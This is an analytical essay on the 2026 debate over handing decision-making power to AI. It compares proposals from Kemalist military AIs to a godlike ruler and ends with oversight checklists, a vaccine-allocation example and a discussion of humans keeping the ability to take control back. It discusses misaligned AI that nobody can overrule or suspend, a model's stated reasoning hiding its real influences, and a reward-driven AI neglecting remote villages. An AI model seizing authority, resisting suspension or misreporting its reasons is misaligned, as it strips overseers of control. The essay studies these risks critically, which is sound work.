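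On 25 November Mills reported in Axios that executives were pushing back against the view, said to be common inside Anthropic, that humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent systems. The report relied on unnamed sources, and its headline was about surrendering human free will. According to the summary in Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*, some employees associated with Dario Amodei believed that people would and should hand over authority safely instead of fighting to keep it.

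Those descriptions differ widely. Surrendering "some decision-making power" could be ordinary delegation, while giving up the fight to keep authority sounds like handing it over. A company couldn't transfer free will to anyone, and people living under a dictator still have it.

Amodei denied the same day that he wanted to surrender human free will to AI, as Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*. In his full post, which NDTV Profit reproduces, he pointed to years of essays in which he called for democratic control of AI. He had also warned that an AI company might seize power, and he said this obviously included a company that then gave that power to an AI. He wrote that if he favoured such a thing, he would argue for it in public, as he had done with other unpopular views.

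He was more ambivalent about automating particular jobs. He wanted limits on using AI to build its successors, because it might then improve faster than people could control. Earlier in November, Anthropic had said it didn't expect that Claude could safely build one leading model after another without meaningful human supervision. He also thought some uses of AI might need to slow down or stop to give workers time to adapt. He thought a mixture of governments, companies, society and individual consumers should settle these questions, rather than any single decision-maker.

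The denial is good evidence of Amodei's public position but not of what his employees believe, so Axios's sources could be right about them even if he is right about himself. Dean Ball of OpenAI, repeating a claim from his October lecture, told Axios that expecting a handover was extremely common among people who work on AI safety. An anonymous survey of staff at the leading companies would be better evidence of what they believe than either the unnamed sources or the denial.

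The main document in the dispute is an old slide that came out in a lawsuit. The newsletter Obsolete attributes it to Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, and reports that it includes a question about the company's vision for a better world, described in brackets as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Nothing else in the dispute fits the idea of a single ruling AI as closely. But the phrase is a few words on a slide several years old, with a joking "=infinity!?" beside the timetable, so it is weak evidence of what Kaplan wanted and even weaker evidence of what the company wants now.

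Obsolete's stronger criticism is that Amodei wants democratic control over a technology that no public voted to build. When CBS asked him in September whether he would give the technology to the government, he suggested joint oversight by several democratic governments and said it would take years. He also thinks very powerful AI could arrive as early as 2027, so by his own estimates the technology could arrive before the oversight. Obsolete doubts that any public would vote to develop AI meant to replace its own labour. That doubt has some support from Blue Rose's finding that 58% of Americans said they would press a button to stop AI, although a real vote would follow a campaign about what people would lose by stopping.

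Amodei accused some rival executives of repeating slogans about human control while selling much the same products as Anthropic. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, agreed with Amodei. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, made a similar complaint about Wang, who had not said that Meta would slow down or that the government should force it to. Altman's remark about agency is also hard to reconcile with his hope of eventually giving the leadership of OpenAI to an AI, unless he, like Amodei, thinks that running an organisation and governing a society are separate matters.

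The rivals also had commercial reasons to speak up. According to Yeni Şafak, some worried privately that talk of giving up control was adding to the political backlash against AI. That backlash had reached possible presidential candidates such as Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland, who cited the Book of Genesis to argue that God had given humanity dominion over the earth. Elon Musk repeated his warning that people will be like pet Labradors once superintelligence arrives.

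A week after the Axios report, Marshall (2026) wrote in *The AI Debate About Human Sovereignty*, a TIME essay, that the world was approaching a point where key decisions across global society could pass from humans to machines. Like Musk's prediction, this is a claim about what could happen, and people who agree with it can still disagree about whether to allow it. Executives who oppose a handover could make their position more credible by naming the decisions they would never let their own systems make and giving someone outside the company the power to check.

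## Proposals for limited, shared or reversible AI rule

Proposals to give AI governing authority range from robot soldiers that refuse to join a coup to a godlike ruler with no instructions. They can be compared by what the AI decides, who sets its aims, who can overrule it, and what happens if it turns out to be misaligned. Several proposals don't address the last point because they assume that the AI is aligned.

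### Soldiers loyal to democracy

In his Astral Codex Ten essay, Scott Alexander arranges his five proposals from weakest to strongest. The weakest, "Kemalist AI", would make military AIs loyal to democracy, so that they would refuse a tyrant's orders as human soldiers can now. The name recalls Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, the founder of modern Turkey, whose army long regarded itself as the guardian of his secular republic. Alexander thinks the alternatives are worse. He argues that dividing command of a machine army among the president, the Speaker of the House and the military chiefs wouldn't help much, because those few people could agree to seize power together. Requiring 51% of voters to approve every order with their own digital keys might work, but he doubts that anyone would set this up.

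The military AIs would decide only whether to obey orders. But nobody could overrule a refusal, since a president with that power could also force them to carry out a coup. A machine army that misjudged what democracy required could do great harm. Turkish officers overthrew an elected prime minister, Adnan Menderes, in 1960, and the new regime hanged him the following year. The army forced out governments again in 1971 and 1980, each time claiming to protect the republic.

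Alexander thinks relying on such AIs would be more final than relying on human soldiers but not fundamentally different. Historical evidence partly supports him. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan found that campaigns against governments succeeded more often when security forces changed sides. But a soldier who refuses alone has little effect. In 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The Chinese leadership replaced him, and the army cleared Tiananmen Square anyway.

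Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power* (2014) that soldiers in a coup mostly try to join the side they expect to win, so that they don't have to fight one another. The Spanish coup of 1981 collapsed after King Juan Carlos appeared on television in uniform to oppose it, which showed wavering officers what the others were likely to do. If Singh is right, protection against coups comes less from soldiers' belief in democracy than from the difficulty of getting thousands of separate people to act together.

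A coup plotter needs many human soldiers to obey, and AI soldiers might remove that obstacle. Suppose a coup needs ten human units, each with an independent 30% chance of refusing. All ten will obey less than 3% of the time. If the units all run one AI model with a 30% chance of refusing, the coup goes ahead 70% of the time. The single model protects democracy better only if it refuses more than about 97% of the time. Human units influence one another, so the real threshold is somewhat lower. Human soldiers also retire, and their replacements bring new opinions from the society they grew up in. An AI's opinions change when somebody retrains it, so whoever controls the training would hold a power that is now spread among many people.

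### An AI president and a parliament of AIs

Alexander's second proposal, "President Claude", would need a constitutional amendment allowing an AI to run for office. He expects the idea to become tempting if corrupt politicians start winning elections with AI-written propaganda while honest AIs already command the army. An AI president would have a president's powers, and in principle Congress could impeach it and voters could dismiss it.

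Those checks depend on the army obeying Congress and the voters. If the same company trained the president and the soldiers, one flaw or hidden loyalty could affect both. The developer could also update an AI president halfway through its term, which might leave voters with a different president from the one they elected, a problem human candidates don't pose. But forbidding updates would leave known faults in place for up to four years. A law could require Congress to approve each update, but members would need independent experts to determine what had changed.

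The third proposal, a "Parliament of Angels", addresses weaknesses in both representative and direct democracy. Representatives may be corrupt or out of touch, and voters seldom have time to study complicated laws. Alexander says interest groups in California exploit voters' lack of time through ballot measures. He gives the imaginary example of an End Homelessness Act that spends one cent on homelessness and $10 billion on the group behind it.

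In his parliament, each citizen would train an AI representative by writing essays, filling in a questionnaire, or naming a favourite political commentator and listing where they disagree. The AI would spend thousands of hours negotiating with everyone else's representatives. It would then vote as the citizen would if she were cleverer and better informed, though she could always override it.

Jairo Gudiño, Umberto Grandi and César Hidalgo (2024) tested a small part of this. They trained language models on Brazilians' choices between policies from the 2022 presidential election, then had the models predict choices they hadn't seen. The predictions were more accurate than assuming that people agreed with everything their preferred candidate proposed. The study tested whether an AI can predict a citizen's current views, but not the views she would hold after studying the question. A government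 could test that by inviting a random sample of citizens to study an issue for a week and comparing their final votes with their AIs' predictions.

A parliament with 200 million AI members might also have far fewer independent decision-makers than members. Suppose one company's model runs 40% of the representatives and misjudges how one in twenty of their owners would vote, always in the same direction. That moves 2% of all votes, enough to turn a 51–49 result into 49–51. Owners could correct the error by voting themselves, but they would first have to notice it, and the representatives are meant to spare them from following every vote.

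### The night watchman and the godlike ruler

Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists the fourth proposal as "Night Watchman". Political philosophers use this term for a state that protects people from violence, theft and fraud, enforces contracts and does nothing else. Robert Nozick defended such a state in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). An AI with that job would have far fewer tasks than a president, but it would not have less power, because it would need enough force to defeat anyone who broke the rules. It would also have to settle disputed questions, such as whether pollution counts as violence against the people who breathe it.

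The fifth proposal is "God". Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, quotes the only instruction Alexander would give an AI of godlike intelligence and benevolence: "Please arrange the universe as you see fit." People could not overrule such an AI, and they would set its aims only through whatever made it benevolent to begin with. If its makers were wrong about its benevolence, people could not correct the mistake.

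Parekh notes that people in the AI industry who describe a good future often mention Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which benevolent AIs called Minds look after people who live in great comfort. Elon Musk considers the novels the best picture of a future with AI. In them, though, people vote on whether to go to war, and those who dislike the Culture can leave it. Alexander's request includes neither a vote on war nor the option to leave.

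These proposals differ so much that saying someone supports "handover" in general means little. According to Parekh, Teslo estimates that 30 to 40% of the AI safety community outside AI companies holds some version of the view, and that the share is higher among people in central roles inside the companies. That estimate could include both people who want robot soldiers to refuse to join a coup and people who want a godlike AI.

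### Acting on what people would want

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, suggested a more definite instruction in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). A superintelligence would act on "our wish if we knew more, thought faster" and were more like the people we want to be. In his simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so what he really wants is box B.

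In Yudkowsky's proposal, the AI would work out what each person would want after learning more and thinking longer, then act only where those wishes agreed. He wanted it to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. He also considered appointing a "last judge", who could preview the outcome and veto it but not change it.

This would avoid making today's values permanent, since the AI would allow for people changing their minds. But there may be no single wish for it to find. Zhou describes every person, group and AI as a coalition of competing wills. A woman may want both to be at home with her children and to sail round the world alone. If she knew more, she would better understand what she would give up with each choice, but she might still be torn. Zhou argues that any permanent settlement between people has permanent losers, who are right to reject it.

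Yudkowsky could reply that the AI would do nothing where people's improved wishes disagreed. That would protect people from some bad decisions, but it would also hurt them if the AI could have cured a disease or stopped a war. Zhou's argument doesn't rule out serving people with mixed desires, since lawyers and doctors do it every day, although their clients and patients can dismiss them.

People's wishes also depend on what they know to be possible. A medieval farmer couldn't have wished for antibiotics, and people today may be just as ignorant of what they would most want in 500 years. The AI could proceed in stages and ask people again as circumstances changed. It would then rely on their actual answers instead of predicting them, which would be safer but would give up much of what makes the proposal distinctive.

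The AI can treat the objections of anyone who wants to overrule it as ignorance. Fred can check whether the AI is right by opening both boxes, but nobody can check what humanity would conclude after a thousand years of thought. A person who disagreed with the AI could therefore never show that it had misread her.

### A guardian with a limited term

In 2012 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed an "AI Nanny" that would protect humanity while people worked out how to build something more powerful safely. It would be somewhat more intelligent than humans and have access to worldwide surveillance and a large force of robots. It would prevent people from developing technologies that threatened its mission and help end disease and material scarcity. Its design would make it very reluctant to change its goals, increase its intelligence quickly, or do anything a strong majority of people would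 oppose if they knew about it beforehand.

Goertzel's AI Nanny would have to give up control within 200 years, but to a more intelligent AI, not to people. The time limit therefore would not end rule by AI.

Critics doubt that a nanny would be much easier to build safely than a superintelligence. Its designers would have to specify limits that it couldn't reinterpret, and it would have to predict what a strong majority would oppose, which is a smaller version of Yudkowsky's problem. Keeping its intelligence close to the human level would make its plans easier to check, but might leave it too weak to stop someone else's more capable AI, which is its main job.

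Koenfucius published an interview in which the chatbot Claude recommended that an AI ruler accept power reluctantly and keep the means of handing it back, like the Roman Cincinnatus. According to tradition, Cincinnatus became dictator in 458 BC, rescued a trapped army and resigned about two weeks later. Roman dictators could serve for at most six months, and for about three centuries they generally respected the limit. But Sulla took the office with no time limit in 82 BC, and Julius Caesar took it for life in 44 BC. Both had armies that nobody in Rome could resist, and an AI Nanny would have that kind of power from its first day.

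A chatbot's preference for reluctant rulers is also weak evidence that it would be a reluctant ruler itself. Similarly, the boy who inherited a company couldn't learn much about the adults who wanted to run it by interviewing them.

### Joint oversight by governments

Dario Amodei has suggested that several democratic governments jointly oversee AI, which would keep people in charge of what it may do. No single president or company would have control, but the governments would need a rule for using their power, and the rule for stopping an AI may matter more than the rule for starting one.

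Suppose five governments oversee an AI that develops a fault, and each has an independent 60% chance of noticing the fault and wanting to stop the AI. They will stop it only 8% of the time if all five have to agree, but 99% of the time if any one of them can stop it alone. However, if each government also has a 10% chance of raising a false alarm in a given year, letting any one of them stop the AI means it will stop needlessly in 41% of years. That many stops would be tolerable for an AI that sets research priorities, but dangerous for one that runs air traffic control, unless there were a safe way to manage without it.

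An alliance of democracies would also leave China's AI outside its control. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes an alternative from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo. The plan lays out what would happen each year until 2040 if the United States made only good choices and everyone else behaved as they normally do, including trying to frustrate American plans. It relies on the United States and China regulating AI jointly. Including China would remove more of the pressure to race than an alliance of democracies could, but it would also give a say to a government that its citizens can't vote out.

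In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) is sceptical of all such plans. He thinks most AI companies know that handover is deeply unpopular and not a good solution, but have nothing better, so they talk about doing something democratic and hope someone will work out the details. He discusses AI researcher Boaz Barak's suggestion that people keep control by using well-aligned AIs to monitor the others and keep misaligned ones too weak to endanger the world. This would require a limit on how fast AI improves, and Mowshowitz says Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one. Mowshowitz concludes that every alternative to handover is at least as bad, except not building superintelligent AI.

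His criticism is fair for a proposal with no voting rule, no inspectors and no plan for a member that refuses to comply. It applies less to AI systems that are good at particular jobs and can't stop people from switching them off. Governments are already deciding how much authority to give those systems.

The eight proposals compare as follows:

| Proposal | What the AI decides | Who sets its aims | Who can overrule it | If it is misaligned |
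|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Military AIs** | Whether to obey orders | Developers and the state | Nobody, by design | It may remove an elected government |
| **AI president** | What a president decides | Developers, with voters choosing among candidates | Congress, courts and voters | They can remove it if the army obeys them |
| **Parliament of AIs** | Laws | Each citizen, through a company's model | Each citizen, for her own vote | Errors partly cancel unless the models share them |
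| **Night watchman** | When to use force against rule-breakers | Whoever writes the rules | Nobody, if it is the strongest force | It may use force for other purposes |
| **Godlike AI** | Everything | The AI | Nobody | There is no remedy |
| **Extrapolated volition** | Matters on which improved wishes agree | Humanity, as the AI predicts it | At most one judge, before it starts | There is no remedy after that |
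| **AI Nanny** | Security and which technologies to allow | Its designers | A strong majority, if it listens | It may ignore its limits or its term |
| **Joint oversight** | What the governments permit | The governments | The governments, under their voting rule | They can stop it if they notice in time |

### A checklist from administrative law

Democracies already give power to bodies that know more than the people overseeing them. A legislature may create an agency to regulate medicines because its members can't judge clinical trials, and the agency may drift from its purpose or grow too close to the companies it regulates. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) draws lessons for using AI to govern AI from how American administrative law deals with these problems. Those lessons suggest the first five questions below.

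1. Does the AI do this job better than the people who would otherwise do it? Congress would have to rebuild itself completely to do the work of its agencies, and Caputo thinks people would likewise be wrong to refuse all expert help from AI.
2. Has an accountable body written down the aim and the limits? Congress has to give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow.
3. Which decisions stay with people? The Supreme Court expects Congress to be explicit when it gives an agency power over a question of major importance. Caputo suggests that humans, or AIs under close human instruction, should set the thresholds for critical risks and the rules for autonomous weapons.
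4. Does the AI give its reasons when it decides, and can somebody check them against the evidence? In 1983 the Supreme Court rejected the government's decision to drop a car safety rule because the regulator hadn't explained why it didn't simply require airbags.
5. Can the people affected see a proposal, object to it and get an answer? In 1977 a federal court refused to enforce a rule on smoked fish because the agency hadn't disclosed its scientific data or answered a serious objection from the industry.
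6. Who can stop the AI, what takes its place, and when does its authority expire?

The sixth question goes beyond Caputo's lessons. A court can send a bad rule back to an agency and expect the officials to obey, but people can't assume that every AI will obey or that somebody else will be able to do its work.

Caputo gives examples of how such rules might apply inside AI companies. An AI could propose how capable a new model must be to need a full safety evaluation, and an accountable person would accept or reject the proposal. An AI could also decide where to send the company's red teams, the testers who try to make a model misbehave, as long as it explained its choices and a human approved any very large shift. If access to computing power became essential to modern life, people might need enforceable rights to it, as they have to some public benefits.

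American law offers a model for limiting delegated power, but it also shows how loose such limits can be. The Supreme Court has struck down laws for lacking an intelligible principle only in 1935, and it has accepted instructions as vague as regulating in the "public interest". An AI given an aim that vague could justify almost anything. In 2024 the court stopped deferring to agencies' reasonable interpretations of unclear laws, partly because deference in effect let agencies help define their own powers. For the same reason, an AI shouldn't have the final say on what its own instructions mean.

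Courts also expect an agency to give its true reasons, not a justification invented afterwards. A model's written reasoning can leave out what influenced its answer, as the Anthropic experiment with hidden hints showed. Caputo hopes that tools for examining a model's internal workings will eventually show people more about an AI's reasons than they can ever learn about an official's. Until then, a decision that people can check by its result or by repeating the calculation is a better candidate for delegation than one they can judge only by its explanation. Caputo calls his analysis preliminary and says administrative law is a poor fit for many problems in AI governance.

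### Sharing vaccines in a pandemic

A pandemic would test the checklist, because delay costs lives and countries disagree about what is fair. Suppose governments pool their spare vaccine doses and ask an AI to divide this week's 3 million between two countries. Country A has 10 million people, many of them old. Each million doses sent there would prevent 2,000 deaths and save an average of 8 years of life per death prevented. Country B has 20 million people, most of them younger. Each million doses sent there would prevent 1,200 deaths and save an average of 20 years of life per death prevented. If these rates hold however many doses each country gets, the best division depends on the aim.

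| Aim | Doses for A | Doses for B | Deaths prevented | Years of life saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give everyone an equal share | 1 million | 2 million | 4,400 | 64,000 |
| Prevent the most deaths | 3 million | 0 | 6,000 | 48,000 |
| Save the most years of life | 0 | 3 million | 3,600 | 72,000 |

Experts disagreed similarly during the Covid-19 pandemic. The World Health Organization planned to start by giving countries vaccine doses in proportion to their populations, while the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues (2020) wanted to put preventing early deaths first. More computing power wouldn't settle this disagreement, so the governments have to choose the aim and write it down. They should also make some decisions themselves, such as whether to send doses to a government that is withholding them from a minority.

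The AI could still do a lot of good within those limits. In December 2021 alone, poorer countries turned down more than 100 million donated Covid-19 vaccine doses, mostly because the doses were about to expire. An AI could plan deliveries around expiry dates and each country's refrigerators, nurses and transport, and update the plan every day. Before relying on it, the governments could run it on records from the last pandemic and compare its plans with those of an experienced human team.

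The AI should publish the data and formula behind every allocation so that independent statisticians can repeat the calculation. Countries could have two days to object before the doses leave. Administrative law usually allows much longer, but waiting months for comments would delay the doses too long. Objections would be especially useful for finding bad data. In 2021 Peru revised its Covid-19 death toll from about 69,000 to more than 180,000. An AI that used the first figure would have sent Peru too few doses, and a doctor in Lima might have been able to point out the undercount. Countries would also have reason to exaggerate their outbreaks, so the AI would need evidence that governments can't easily change, such as the amount of virus in sewage.

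If the AI turned out to be misaligned, the harm would depend on how many doses it could redirect before anyone noticed. For example, an AI rewarded for getting doses used quickly might send them to countries with good roads and neglect remote villages. The governments could limit this harm by capping how much any country's share can change in a week, letting an independent panel suspend the system, and ending its mandate after six months unless they vote to renew it. If the panel suspended the AI, the governments could divide the doses by population. This plan would be worse than a good AI's, but people could work it out with a spreadsheet and start using it the same day.

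Even an excellent AI could not share vaccines that countries refused to give it. COVAX, the international scheme for sharing Covid-19 vaccines, hoped to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021 but delivered fewer than half of them. Rich countries had bought much of the supply, and India restricted exports that spring when its own outbreak worsened. An AI with the power to seize vaccines from factories could have overcome this, but it would also have needed the power to overrule elected governments in an emergency, and those governments would have found it much harder to suspend.

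### Whether people could still take power back

People could easily take vaccine allocation back from an AI by dividing doses by population, but taking back a power grid would be much harder once the last engineer who could run it by hand had retired. In the lecture that OpenAI published, Ball allows that people might benefit greatly from machines that cared about them, but he also thinks people who had lost their economic and political power might become less and less able to influence events.

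Some skills fade quickly. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to find bowel growths that can turn into cancer. The doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of examinations before they started using AI, but in only 22.4% of those they later did without it. The researchers didn't assign doctors at random, so a change in patients or workload may explain part of the drop.

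Pilots lose some abilities faster than others. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with parts of the automation switched off. The pilots still handled the controls fairly well, even those who seldom practised, but they had more trouble tracking the plane's position and working out which instrument had failed. Governing depends far more on this second kind of skill, so officials may lose the ability to tell when a forecast is wrong even if they can still fill in every form.

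Organisations can forget skills too. American nuclear weapons makers stopped producing a secret material called Fogbank around 1989. When they needed it again a decade later, they had kept few records of the process and nearly everyone who knew it had retired or left, as the Government Accountability Office reported in 2009. They eventually made it again, after years of delay and at a cost of tens of millions of dollars. So a lost skill may be recoverable, but not necessarily in time to deal with a misaligned AI.

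The delay can determine whether delegation was sensible in the first place. In the earlier example of an AI that makes one decision a month, an owner who could replace a misaligned AI with a human after a month could accept up to a 75% chance of misalignment. If it took six months to get a capable human back in charge, a misaligned AI would leave her 480 points worse off instead of 80, and the highest acceptable chance would fall to 33%, even though the AI would be no worse and she would have the same legal right to dismiss it.

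People can keep the ability to take control if they plan for it. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine by taking over the computers that controlled the grid. Engineers drove to the substations and switched the power back on by hand within hours, because the old manual equipment still worked and people knew how to use it. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars in the 1990s, when satellite navigation made it seem pointless. It brought the training back in 2015 in case an enemy disabled the satellites.

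A government could similarly run an office without AI for a week each year, and treat a failed exercise as a reason not to delegate more work. It would also need to know how much it had already delegated. Mowshowitz reports that Apollo Research, a group that studies the risks of advanced AI, wants the US government to get reports on how far AI companies have automated the development of their own systems. Such reports would be useful for ministries and armies too. The exercises would be slow and expensive, and an office under pressure to save money would be tempted to skip them, so the law would probably have to require them.

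People may also lose the will to step in. Mowshowitz quotes Teslo as saying that some people building AI in San Francisco want an outside force to stop them because they feel unable to stop themselves. He also quotes roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, who thinks that organisations, whatever their original goal, give more and more of themselves to AI because those that do so succeed. Officials whose office runs smoothly on AI might likewise feel unable to take back work they no longer enjoy or understand.

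A government could take power away from one AI and still use AI. A ministry could switch to another company's system, or have an AI write down its methods as rules that people can follow, as Koster's team did with the rule for sharing a common pool. Another AI could retrain the staff. These options are useful only if the replacement doesn't share the first system's faults and people still know enough to compare the two.

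A country that had lost its own experts could borrow some from a neighbour that had automated less. If one AI ran every country's grid, courts and hospitals, its neighbours would have lost their experts too.
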